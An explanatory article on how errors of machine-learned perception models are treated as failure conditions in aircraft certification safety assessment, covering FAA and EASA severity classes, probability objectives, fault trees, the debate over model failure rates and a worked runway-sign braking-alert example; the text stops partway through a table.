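# How machine-learning mistakes become aircraft failure conditions in safety assessment

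## Aircraft safety assessment and where a learned model fits in it

In an aircraft safety assessment, a manufacturer shows a regulator, as part of certification, that failures in an aircraft's systems will not hurt people more often than the rules allow. For large aeroplanes, the governing US rule is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards, which applies to nearly all the equipment on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a counterpart with the same number. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised its rule in August 2024, it described a system safety assessment as a structured process for finding risks in the design of aircraft systems and showing that the systems meet their safety requirements (Federal Register, 2024).

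Engineers designed aircraft safety assessment around two sources of failure. Hardware breaks at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate how often from service records. People also make mistakes in requirements, design or code, and these mistakes are in the product from the first day. A learned model adds a third source. It can run exactly as its builders intended, on working hardware, and still give wrong answers to some inputs, because no finite set of examples determines the right answer for every input. The harm a wrong answer can do depends on how the aircraft uses it, so the assessment starts with the effects on the aircraft.

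### From the whole aircraft down to its parts

The usual procedure comes from two recommended practices that SAE International, an engineering standards body, revised in December 2023. Its *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), or ARP4754B, covers development, and the companion ARP4761A contains the safety assessment methods. A separate document, DO-178C, covers software. Regulators do not require applicants to use these documents. The FAA accepts the methods in the two practices as valid in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its advisory circular for section 25.1309, but applicants may propose others.

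The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended. This includes both loss of function, where the system gives no output when someone needs one, and malfunction, where it gives a wrong output, which may go unnoticed. An error is a mistake by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. It may cause a failure but does not count as one. A failure condition is a condition that affects the aeroplane, its occupants or other people, and that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to, given the phase of flight, the weather and outside events such as a bird strike. For example, a dead chip in an altimeter is a failure, and if it causes the display to show a wrong altitude without warning while the crew descends through cloud, the result is a failure condition.

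Assessors class loss and malfunction separately because the severity often differs. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), the corresponding circular for small aeroplanes, gives sample classifications for light single-engine aircraft that fly on instruments. Losing all display of altitude is hazardous, and displaying a misleading altitude is catastrophic. Losing the autopilot with a warning is minor, but an autopilot that moves the controls wrongly can be anything from major to catastrophic, depending on how much authority it has over them. Loss of heading and misleading heading are both major. The FAA usually considers a heading hazardously misleading when it is more than 10 degrees off and nobody notices. Such thresholds matter for learned models because their numerical outputs are almost never exactly right.

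Safety assessment begins with the functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as showing the pilots their altitude or slowing the aircraft on the ground, and consider what would follow if each one stopped or went wrong. They classify each resulting failure condition by its effects on the aircraft, the crew's workload and the people aboard. At this level the classification does not depend on how a function is implemented, so a wrong altitude is as dangerous from a neural network as from a pressure gauge. Engineers then assess each system in turn. The design starts to matter at this stage, but they do not need to follow every internal detail. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind ahead of the aircraft. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures can be reduced to false alerts, misleading information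 and loss of the ability to predict.

The next step is the preliminary system safety assessment, in which engineers take a proposed architecture and work out how failures of its parts could combine to produce each failure condition. They derive failure probability budgets for the parts from the tolerable probability of the condition. If no available part can meet its budget, they change the architecture, for instance by adding a second sensor or a monitor.

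A system safety assessment verifies the implemented system against its requirements. An aircraft safety assessment then considers all the systems together, because failure conditions that are minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

### Severity and allowable probability

The severity of a failure condition determines its safety objective, which is the highest average probability per flight hour that the regulator will accept. The FAA's figures for large and small aeroplanes are as follows.

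| Severity | Typical effect | Large aeroplanes | Small, Class I | Small, Class II | Small, Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
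| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

Conditions with no safety effect have no probability limit. Class I typically means one piston engine and at most 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg). Class II covers turbine and multi-engine aircraft up to the same weight, and Class III covers heavier ones. Class IV covers small commuter aeroplanes and has the same probability limits as large aeroplanes. The small-aeroplane circular dates from 2011 and was written for an older version of its rule. A newer industry standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* (2021), classifies failure conditions similarly.

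The European scheme for large aeroplanes is the same as the FAA's. The FAA added the hazardous class to its rule only in 2024, and its terms now match those in EASA's advisory text. Bentley (2024), writing for the European training firm Sofema Aviation Services, gives EASA's classes in nearly the FAA's words, and Sofema Aviation Services (2024) gives 10⁻⁹ as the European ceiling on the probability of a catastrophic condition.

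That ceiling goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority took the probability of a severe accident to be about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of such accidents. That left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system-related catastrophes. Analysing every hazard to prove the total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA used the same reasoning for light aircraft. Single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident in poor visibility per ten thousand flight hours, systems again accounted for a tenth, and the agency assumed ten catastrophic conditions, which gives 10⁻⁶ each. The light-aircraft limit is a thousand times higher because the accident rate was a hundred times higher and the assumed number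 of catastrophic conditions was ten times lower.

The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines. It requires no probability calculation for a minor condition, and it can accept a calculated value of up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. But a single failure must not lead to a catastrophic condition, however reliable the part, and a calculated value below 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

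"Average" here means the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the life of the whole fleet, divided by the fleet's flight hours. If a condition can arise only in one phase, such as landing, the assessor may not average its probability over the hours of a long cruise. The assessor instead calculates the probability per flight and divides it by one hour. The FAA also normally expects assessors to assign a probability of 1 to weather in which the aircraft is designed to operate, such as cloud. So if a camera-based function works badly in fog and the aircraft is approved to land in fog, the assessor cannot use the rarity of fog to lower the calculated probability.

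### Numbers for hardware, rigour for design

A pump or a circuit board fails at a rate that its maker can estimate from service history, and an engineer can compare that rate with an allowed limit. Design errors have no comparable rate. Engineers traditionally caught them by testing a system exhaustively, and the FAA still allows this for simple systems. When a system has too many states to test, engineers rely on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

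The more severe the effects of a function's failure could be, the higher its development assurance level (DAL) and the more work it requires. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the usual scheme for large aeroplanes, in which a function gets level A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor and E if it would have no safety effect. The required level can also be lower for small aeroplanes. A primary system whose failure would be catastrophic typically needs level C in Class I, B in Class III and A in Class IV.

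*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that both safeguards depend on the severity of the same failure conditions, so a more dangerous function gets both a lower allowable probability and a stricter level. In conventional systems, though, engineers apply the numerical objective only down to the hardware. The prevailing software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probability and call for process rigour instead. Under DO-178C, for example, a developer must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, to the tests of that code and to the results.

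### A fault tree with three events

Engineers connect the budgets of the parts to the failure condition with a fault tree. The failure condition is at the top, and logic gates connect it to the events that could cause it. At an OR gate, any one event is enough, and the analyst adds the events' probabilities if they are small. At an AND gate, all the events must happen, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities if the events are independent. The FAA's circular for large aeroplanes includes a worked example with a flight time of 2.5 hours, in which one branch requires three failures together.

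| Event | Failure rate per hour | Exposure time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1, active | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Failure 2, hidden | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 hours | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| Failure 3, hidden | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All three | | | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Each probability is the failure rate times the exposure time. Failure 2 has a fifth of the failure rate of failure 1 but is eighty times as probable, because it is hidden and can persist from flight to flight until someone checks for it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability per flight, and dividing that by the flight length of 2.5 hours gives 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour. The full tree has seven combinations of failures, whose probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This is just within the objective for a catastrophic condition. The example design still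 does not comply, because the FAA separately limits pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden, and some pairs in the tree exceed those limits.

The multiplication holds only if the failures are independent. Suppose one maintenance mistake could cause both hidden failures and is as likely as failure 2 alone. The branch then has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ times 4 × 10⁻³, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, two thousand times the original figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The FAA's list of possible sources includes loss of power, design errors and a failed sensor that feeds several systems. Any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure, and a single failure must not be catastrophic.

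All three events in the table concern parts that work for a time and then stop working. Conventional software does not fail in that way. Code that mishandles a certain input has done so since it was written, and it will give the same wrong result whenever that input occurs. The number of hours flown is of little use in predicting when that will happen. Nobody can look up a rate for an undiscovered fault, and once a fault is found, the sensible response is to remove it. Software therefore gets an assurance level, and the probabilities in the tree cover the hardware. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors either, so an assessor who relies on the crew has to show that they will notice the problem and can reasonably be expected to deal with it in time.

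### The learned model and its mistakes

Aviation engineers use a few basic machine learning (ML) terms. The first three definitions below follow *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024).

- A learned model is a mathematical formula that a learning algorithm constructs from data. Developers build it on training data and evaluate it on separate test data. Most work in aviation concerns static models, which stop changing once training is over.
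- An ML component is the part of a system that contains one or more learned models, in hardware or software, together with the pre-processing of their inputs and the post-processing of their outputs. EASA calls it the AI/ML constituent.
- The operational design domain is the description of the inputs or conditions for which the developers design the model or component, for example certain runway types, light levels and distances.
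- A false negative is a failure to report something that is there, such as a runway in plain view.
- A false positive is a report of something that is not there.

An ML mistake is a wrong output from a model whose code and hardware are working as built. It does not fit neatly into the FAA's definitions, because nothing has broken and there is no moment after which the model "no longer" functions as intended. In one respect it resembles a software fault, since, as Pai points out, a static model always gives the same response to the same input. But developers expect even a good model to get some share of its inputs wrong, and they can measure that share on test data but cannot remove it by correcting a line of code. This share somewhat resembles a part's failure rate, though engineers disagree on whether it can be used as one in a fault tree.

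Development assurance is also hard to apply to a learned model. Durand and colleagues, who worked on autonomous flight at the company Xwing, note that a model may have millions of parameters and use different subsets of them for different inputs, so nobody can trace the effect of a single parameter on the output. The parameter values come from training on example data and correspond to no written requirement, so developers can do little to satisfy software rules that require them to match each requirement to the code that implements it. Developers could trace the data instead, and Durand and colleagues argue for shifting much of the effort there.

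An assessor can still trace a mistake from the model up to the aircraft. In an illustrative hazard assessment for an aircraft that lands by camera, Durand and colleagues list the failure mode "runway not detected" under the function of runway detection. They class it as major, with level C and an allowable probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. (By the FAA's conversion, this is ten times looser than the limit for a major condition on a large aeroplane and equal to the limit for Class I.) The sequence starts when the image shows a runway and the model reports none. The ML component malfunctions only if its post-processing lets the mistake through, and a filter that compares several images in a row may well reject a single wrong output. The malfunction becomes a system failure if nothing else in the landing system compensates for it. In Durand and colleagues' design, conventional monitors bound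 the model's output, and the model does not operate the controls directly. Whether the system failure then produces a major failure condition or a milder one depends on the aircraft's height, the weather and what the crew can still see and do.

A failure can change type as its effects pass from the model to the aircraft. A detector that wrongly reports an empty scene has malfunctioned, but pilots relying on it for an alert hear nothing, so for them the function is lost. Engineers set requirements by working backward through the same chain. They start from the probability that the rules allow for the failure condition, then take as much credit as they can justify for the crew, the other equipment and the post-processing. This determines how often the model may be wrong.

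## The dispute over whether a learned model has a failure rate

An assessor can put a learned model into a fault tree only if its mistakes have a probability, and aviation engineers disagree about whether they do. Ganesh Pai described the disagreement in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, posted to the System Safety mailing list in August 2023. Two committees, G-34 at SAE International and WG-114 at the European standards body EUROCAE, were writing a joint standard on machine learning for aviation (ARP6983). Their members were debating whether a model has failure modes (particular ways of going wrong) and failure rates. According to Pai, opinions had split as they do over conventional software. He also thought EASA contradicted itself, because it accepted failure modes and failure rates for models while holding that software has neither.

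Identifying a learned model's failure modes is easier than deciding whether it has a failure rate. A sign detector can miss a sign or report one that is not there, and engineers can catalogue such possibilities for a model as they do for a radio. They must keep the component's wrong behaviour separate from its causes, as Pai (2019) had noted on the same list in *Failure Modes in ML*. For example, a missed sign is a failure mode, while mislabelled training images are one possible cause of it.

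The document Pai meant was the proposed second issue of EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA asked applicants to identify a model's failure modes and the associated "failure/error rates", and to use the results in the fault tree whenever the assessment had to be quantitative. It conceded in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging. EASA kept the footnote in the final version of March 2024 but replaced "failure rates" with the probability that a failure mode occurs. The new wording settles little, because applicants still have to derive a number from test results.

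### Failures, faults and mistakes

A pilot who sees a wrong value on a display cannot tell whether a part has broken, the code contains an error or a model has made a mistake, but these causes are very different for the engineers who have to prevent them.

| | Random hardware failure | Software fault | ML mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Wear, or a chance event such as radiation upsetting a chip | A human error in the code or its requirements | The model generalises wrongly from its training examples |
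| Link to a requirement | The part no longer meets its specification | Engineers can trace the fault to a line of code or a requirement | No single parameter corresponds to a requirement |
| Repair | Replace the part; the new one has the same failure rate | Correct the code, which removes the fault | Retrain the model, which can introduce mistakes on other inputs |
| Test coverage | Trials and service records of many copies give a rate | Coverage measures reveal code that no test has run | One test can exercise every neuron |
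| Accepted residue | Yes, as a number | Only tacitly, and without a number | Yes, as a measured share of inputs |
| Same input again | The part may or may not fail | The same wrong result | The same wrong output |

Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, describes a typical software fault in which two threads of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Such a fault is gone once a programmer corrects it, but a model's mistakes seldom have a single location. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several sources of these mistakes, including gaps in the training data, wrong labels, and a tendency to do worse on rare cases than on common ones. Models also pick up accidental patterns, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied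 on snow in the background.

Developers can respond to errors by adding examples and retraining. But training adjusts parameters that the model uses for many inputs, so a change that corrects errors on images taken in low sun can cause errors on images the old model got right. Programmers also re-test corrected code for side effects, but they can see which lines they changed. Retraining can change a network's output on any input, so developers have to measure its performance again over the whole operational design domain.

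Software testers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code is superfluous. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, which makes the figure worthless as evidence. Testers instead have to consider how well their examples cover the inputs that the model will meet. Formal proof methods do not scale to large networks, and the National Academies committee concludes that verification has to rely on testing, including tests that estimate error rates.

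Developers also ship learned models with known mistakes if the share of mistakes is low enough, whereas nobody writes "2% wrong results" into a software requirement. The National Academies committee states that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that system designers must allow for this.

A static model is as deterministic as a conventional program, so its mistakes are systematic, like software faults. The same input produces the same mistake every time. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, likewise describe model outputs as neither random nor unpredictable.

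By contrast, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a working group with members from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other companies, calls machine learning stochastic by nature and holds that models have both random and systematic errors. Much of this disagreement disappears if one specifies where chance enters. Chance affects training, since a different sample of examples would have produced a somewhat different model, and it affects operation, because nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next. But once training is over, a static model computes a fixed function, so the same image always produces the same answer.

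Two pumps of the same type rarely break in the same hour, but two copies of one network make the same mistake when they receive the same image, so adding a second copy for redundancy gives no protection against that mistake. EASA therefore tells applicants who duplicate a function to check that the supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors.

### A probability for a fixed function

A deterministic model can still have a failure probability. It is like a printed table of logarithms with a few wrong entries. The table never changes, but someone using it will hit a wrong entry with a definite frequency that depends on which numbers they look up.

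Pai defines the failure probability of a model in this way. For each possible input x, let p(x) be the probability that x occurs in service, and let w(x) be 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · p(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs. In words, it adds up how often each input occurs, counting only the inputs that the model gets wrong. This equals the share of wrong answers in an endless sequence of inputs drawn from p. The network determines w and the world determines p, so all the chance in the result comes from the world.

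A hypothetical detector misses 2% of signs in clear light and 40% in low sun. If 1% of its encounters with signs happen in low sun, its overall miss rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 2.4%. If 10% do, the rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%. An airline could therefore more than double the miss rate by moving the aircraft to a schedule with more dawn departures, without changing the detector.

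An assessor also has to refine the definition before using it. Pai treats every incorrect response as a failure, but a missed sign and a false alarm usually have effects of different severity. Delseny and colleagues note that a car that misses a pedestrian can kill, while braking for a pedestrian who is not there is less serious. The assessor therefore needs a separate sum for each failure mode, and EASA asks for a probability for each failure mode that matters to safety. If the output is a number such as a heading, somebody also has to decide how large an error counts as wrong.

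Safety objectives are usually set per flight hour, but a model makes its mistakes per input. Delseny and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a pedestrian detector that fails on one obstacle in a thousand. It would fail 0.06 times per hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. Because the hourly rate depends on the surroundings as well as the model, "probability" is a better word than "rate" for how likely the model itself is to fail on an input.

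### The case for treating a model like a part

Durand and colleagues base their whole certification proposal on such a probability. They argue that the model's measured performance should count as evidence, as in hardware qualification, and choose not to examine its internals. The applicant lists the conditions in which the model will operate, such as weather, time of day and runway type, with their expected proportions, which correspond to p in Pai's sum. A separate team keeps a test set that the developers never see. It includes rare cases, weighted by how likely they are in operation. The applicant then estimates the model's failure probability and compares it with the budget from the fault tree.

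Durand and colleagues keep development assurance, giving their model an assurance level as well as a probability. They note that EASA regards the probability as necessary but insufficient. That position is sensible because a model can score well even if the test set left something out.

Delseny and colleagues also want the system specification to state a model's acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware. They describe three cases, which engineers could not tell apart without a number. If the model's error probability is much higher than the risk that the system may carry, careful development cannot make up the difference, and the system needs an independent safeguard that catches the errors. If the two are of the same order, engineers have to control the model's errors and ordinary engineering faults together. If the model's errors are much rarer, ordinary faults dominate and the existing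 standards are enough.

### The argument from software

Khlaaf takes the opposite position and considers fault trees and similar methods unsuitable for AI. She argues that hardware safety techniques rely on measured random failures of parts whose functions engineers understand, whereas software failures are systematic. In her view, measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help uncover the design problems behind the failures. She adds that AI models are even more complex than other software and behave non-deterministically.

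The point about non-determinism does not apply to the static networks that aviation engineers propose. Khlaaf was writing about AI in general, including large multi-purpose models such as GPT-3. Her warning about design problems is more serious. An engineer who sees only "2.4%" may accept the detector and never learn that low sun is a problem. But that is a reason not to stop at the average, since the same test data, sorted by light, would reveal the problem. Khlaaf also uses likelihoods herself. Her example of a risk assessment grades a hazard from a language model as "occasional", which means a probability between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. She objects to treating the reliability of a component as a measure of the safety of the system.

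Engineers have had this argument about conventional software for decades. In the two papers usually cited, both from 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and, separately, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued mainly that testing cannot demonstrate the extremely low failure rates required in aviation. If a system runs for n hours without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still take 340 years. This limits what testing can show, but it leaves open whether software has a failure probability.

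The same limit applies to learned models, so testing alone cannot show that a model meets the objective for a catastrophic condition. But many proposed uses allow much higher failure probabilities. In Durand and colleagues' example, the allowable probability of a missed runway is 10⁻⁴ per approach. By the same rule, 30,000 independent approaches without a miss would support that figure, which is laborious but possible. The approaches must be separate because successive frames of one video are too similar to count as independent evidence.

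In one respect, a learned model's failure rate is easier to measure than that of conventional software. Testers find few or no failures in good conventional software, and when they do find one, programmers fix it, so the test results apply to an earlier version of the program. If a detector misses 2% of signs, testers would expect about 200 misses on 10,000 independent images of signs. They could then place the true rate between roughly 1.7% and 2.3%, provided that the images are representative. After the model is retrained, testers have to start the count again, and they need a new test set if developers used the old one to guide the retraining.

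So far, theory has not provided an easy way to establish a model's failure rate. Delseny and colleagues tried a classic bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation. For a network with a complexity measure of 100,000, guaranteeing a gap of 10⁻⁵ would require around 10¹⁵ training examples. They call the approach correct but intractable. Testing on separate data needs far fewer examples, since 300,000 independent samples without an error would support a rate below 10⁻⁵, but it is more vulnerable to a poor choice of test data.

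So the comparison with software shows that engineers can substantiate moderate failure probabilities for a model but not extreme ones. It does not show that a model's failure probability is meaningless.

### Insufficient performance

Car makers have a separate category for this problem. ISO 26262, their main safety standard for electronic systems, covers hazards caused by faults. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise without a fault because the function is not good enough for the situation. If a camera system misses a pedestrian against a low sun, the system has a performance insufficiency and the low sun is the triggering condition.

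This approach describes an ML mistake better than "failure" does. It also directs engineers towards finding the triggering conditions, which Khlaaf finds lacking in the methods borrowed from hardware. But engineers still need numbers. Pai cites work on pedestrian detection in which engineers following this approach set validation targets for a model, including quantitative performance requirements. He finds that the work gives little explanation of how the numbers follow from the safety objectives.

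Pai himself combines the two ideas. In a fault tree for a braking system, which the next section examines, he includes an event for the ML component's malfunction, which he calls insufficient performance, and gives it a probability. He acknowledges that this departs from the recommended practice, in which the basic events of a fault tree are hardware failures with known rates. He argues that fault trees can work with any probability, whether or not it comes from a rate, and that he uses the tree to set requirements, not to verify them. This defence is convincing for setting requirements, but showing that a real model meets the probability is harder and still has to be done.

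The label matters under the FAA's ban on single failures that lead to a catastrophic condition. If an ML mistake counts as a failure, the rule forbids any design in which a model could cause a catastrophe by itself, even if its mistakes are extremely rare. If it counts as an insufficiency, it is less clear that the rule applies. A strict reader could even leave the mistake out of the assessment, since the FAA defines failure conditions in terms of failures and errors. Aircraft engineers who adopt the automotive term would therefore have to state that performance insufficiencies can also cause failure conditions.

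### When the mix of inputs changes

The most damaging objection to a model's failure probability is that the probability is valid only while the mix of inputs stays the same. Pai lists this among the threats to his own method, since the probability of a missed detection may change with the inputs. He answers that engineers must describe the operational design domain carefully and state how long they expect the mix to remain stable.

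The National Academies committee explains that statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error by accepting worse results on rare cases, so the overall error rises when drift makes those cases common. This often happens when a system trained on patients at a university hospital is moved to a hospital with a very different population, such as military veterans.

Hardware reliability also depends on conditions. The aviation definition that Delseny and colleagues quote is the probability that an item works "under specified conditions" for a specified period, and a pump that runs hot will not last as long as its data sheet states. Engineers understand heat and vibration and can allow for them, but they may not know which conditions matter for a network, as the bears in the snow illustrate. A model's failure probability is therefore as legitimate as a pump's, but harder to apply to new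 conditions.

The simplest way for engineers to make the estimated failure rate more robust is to report the miss rate for each condition separately. In the invented example, the overall rate is a weighted average, so it must lie between 2% and 40% whatever the mix of conditions. An assessor who does not trust the estimated share of low sun can use the low-sun rate of 40%. This may even be normal practice, because if a regulator treated low sun as the FAA treats cloud, the assessor could not take credit for its rarity.

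Another option is to exclude low sun from the operational design domain. The relevant miss rate is then 2%, but the system has to detect when it must not operate. For low sun, a clock, a position and a compass heading would be enough. For fog or glare, the system might need a second learned model to recognise the condition, and the National Academies committee warns that such a detector will also make errors.

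Whichever they choose, engineers can check their assumptions in service. EASA asks applicants to decide beforehand which data the system will record, and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether the design assumptions still hold. An applicant who assumed low sun in 1% of cases would find out after some months if the figure was actually 10%.

Even a correct average can mislead when it goes into an AND gate. Suppose the pilots are the other safeguard, and they overlook 1% of signs in clear light and 10% in low sun, which dazzles them as it does the camera. If 10% of encounters happen in low sun, the detector misses 5.8% of signs overall and the pilots miss 1.9%. Multiplying these averages gives a 0.11% chance that both miss the same sign. But low sun is a common cause of both failures, so the assessor has to multiply the rates within each light condition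 before averaging. That gives 0.9 × 2% × 1% plus 0.1 × 40% × 10%, or 0.42%, nearly four times as much.

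## Runway sign detection in an emergency braking system

Airports put up No Entry signs where aircraft must not taxi, such as at the wrong end of a one-way taxiway or where a road branches off. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) examines a system meant to help when a crew overlooks one. A neural network detects the signs in camera images, and the aircraft then warns the crew or brakes. A year later, Pai reused the example, corrected parts of the safety assessment and calculated how often the network may miss a sign in a single image if the alert is to meet its safety objective. Pai believes nobody had derived a model's performance requirements from a safety objective this systematically before.

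### From the camera to the cockpit

A forward-facing camera records video, and pre-processing turns it into images like those the network was trained on. The network is convolutional, a type commonly used for images, and checks each image separately for a sign. Post-processing confirms a sign if enough of 12 successive results are detections, in any order. A controller then notifies the aircraft's flight warning system, which alerts the crew that they are close to a restricted area. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out.

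In the 2024 design, the step that pools the 12 results belonged to the braking controller. Pai moves it into the ML component, together with the network and the pre-processing. The component then malfunctions only if it fails to confirm a sign, so missing the sign in a single image is not by itself a malfunction.

The number 12 comes from the aircraft's stopping distance. Pai lists a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. If the system first has to recognise the sign from 85 metres away, about 19 metres are left for detecting it, and the aircraft crosses them in 1.2 seconds. Taking 12 images in that time requires ten a second, or one about every 1.5 metres.

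Pai treats the pilots as the main protection, since they look out for signs and slow down anyway. The alert is an extra layer for when they are distracted, so Pai classifies losing it or getting a wrong one as a minor condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The classification depends on how the aircraft uses the network. In slides on an earlier version of the system, the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics in Munich gave the same kind of network different assurance levels for different uses: D if it only announces signs to a pilot, C if it can also make an emergency stop that the pilot can override, and A or B if it guides an unmanned aircraft on the ground. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) combines assurance methods for machine learning with protection from other parts of the system to reach level C.

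### A budget for the ML component

In Pai's fault tree, the alert malfunctions if the warning system's indication malfunctions, if other hardware fails at random or if the ML component malfunctions. Any one of these events is enough, so the sum of their budgets must not exceed the objective for the alert. Programming errors in the controller or the warning system could also make the alert malfunction, but the tree leaves them out, as fault trees usually do.

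Dmitriev and colleagues had distinguished loss of the alert from malfunction of the alert in their hazard assessment, but they listed only false alerts as malfunctions. When the network missed a sign, they counted the missing alert as a loss. Pai considers this incorrect because the alert can be missing while the braking and warning systems are both working and available.

The crew gets no alert about a sign whether the camera has failed or the network has missed the sign, but engineers need different remedies for the two. A failed camera stops sending data, which a monitor can detect, and the crew can then get a message that the function is unavailable. A network that misses a sign produces the same output as it does on an empty taxiway, so a monitor that checks only whether the equipment is running will not detect the error. Pai therefore splits the malfunction into two mutually exclusive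 cases, a false alert and a missing alert. The loss and the malfunction are both minor here, so mislabelling a missed sign as a loss doesn't change the probability objective. But if the known loss of some other function on a large aeroplane were minor and an undetected wrong output were hazardous, the same mislabelling would give the network an objective ten thousand times too lenient.

The limit is a probability per flight hour, but the network has to find a sign only a couple of times per flight, so an analyst has to convert the limit to a probability per flight. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* defines the regulatory quantity as the average probability of the condition per flight, divided by the average flight length. Multiplying the hourly limit by the average flight length therefore gives the limit per flight.

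| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Limit for a minor condition | 10⁻³ per flight hour |
| Multiply by the average flight of 4 hours | 4 × 10⁻³ per flight |
| Share that the fault tree gives to missed signs, a tenth | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight |
| Divide by an average of 2 signs per flight | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign |

Pai gives the last two figures and the assumptions about flight length and signs, and the first two rows show how they relate to the limit. Pai labels the result "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others. Dividing by two makes sense if a flight has two taxi operations, one before take-off and one after landing, and the aircraft passes one sign in each. The ML component may then fail to confirm a sign in one of every 5,000 encounters.

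Multiplying by the flight length makes the budget depend on how long the aircraft flies, although the alert matters only while it taxis. On ten-hour flights with the same two signs, the budget would be 5 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, two and a half times as large.

### Twelve images and six hits

Pai requires the network to detect the sign in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the alert fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image, and suppose that the images are independent trials with the same p, like 12 tosses of a biased coin. The probability of exactly k misses is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12, written C(12, k), times p for each miss and 1 − p for each hit. The alert fails with the sum of these probabilities from 7 misses upwards:

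P(no alert) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, the terms are as follows.

| Misses | Ways to arrange them | Probability of each arrangement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 | 220 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | at most 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
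| Total | | | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The alert fails in about one encounter out of 20,000, a quarter of the allowed rate. Because the post-processing pools the images, the alert fails 2,000 times less often than the detector does on a single image. The alert still meets its target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ as long as the single-image miss rate p is no higher than 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

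The limit on p also depends on how many detections the post-processing requires. Pai considers thresholds from 5 to 7. The false confirmations in the table below are for an invented network that reports a sign in 5% of images without one, again with independent errors.

| Hits needed | Alert fails if p is 10% | Highest tolerable p | Chance of confirming a sign that is not there |
|---|---|---|---|
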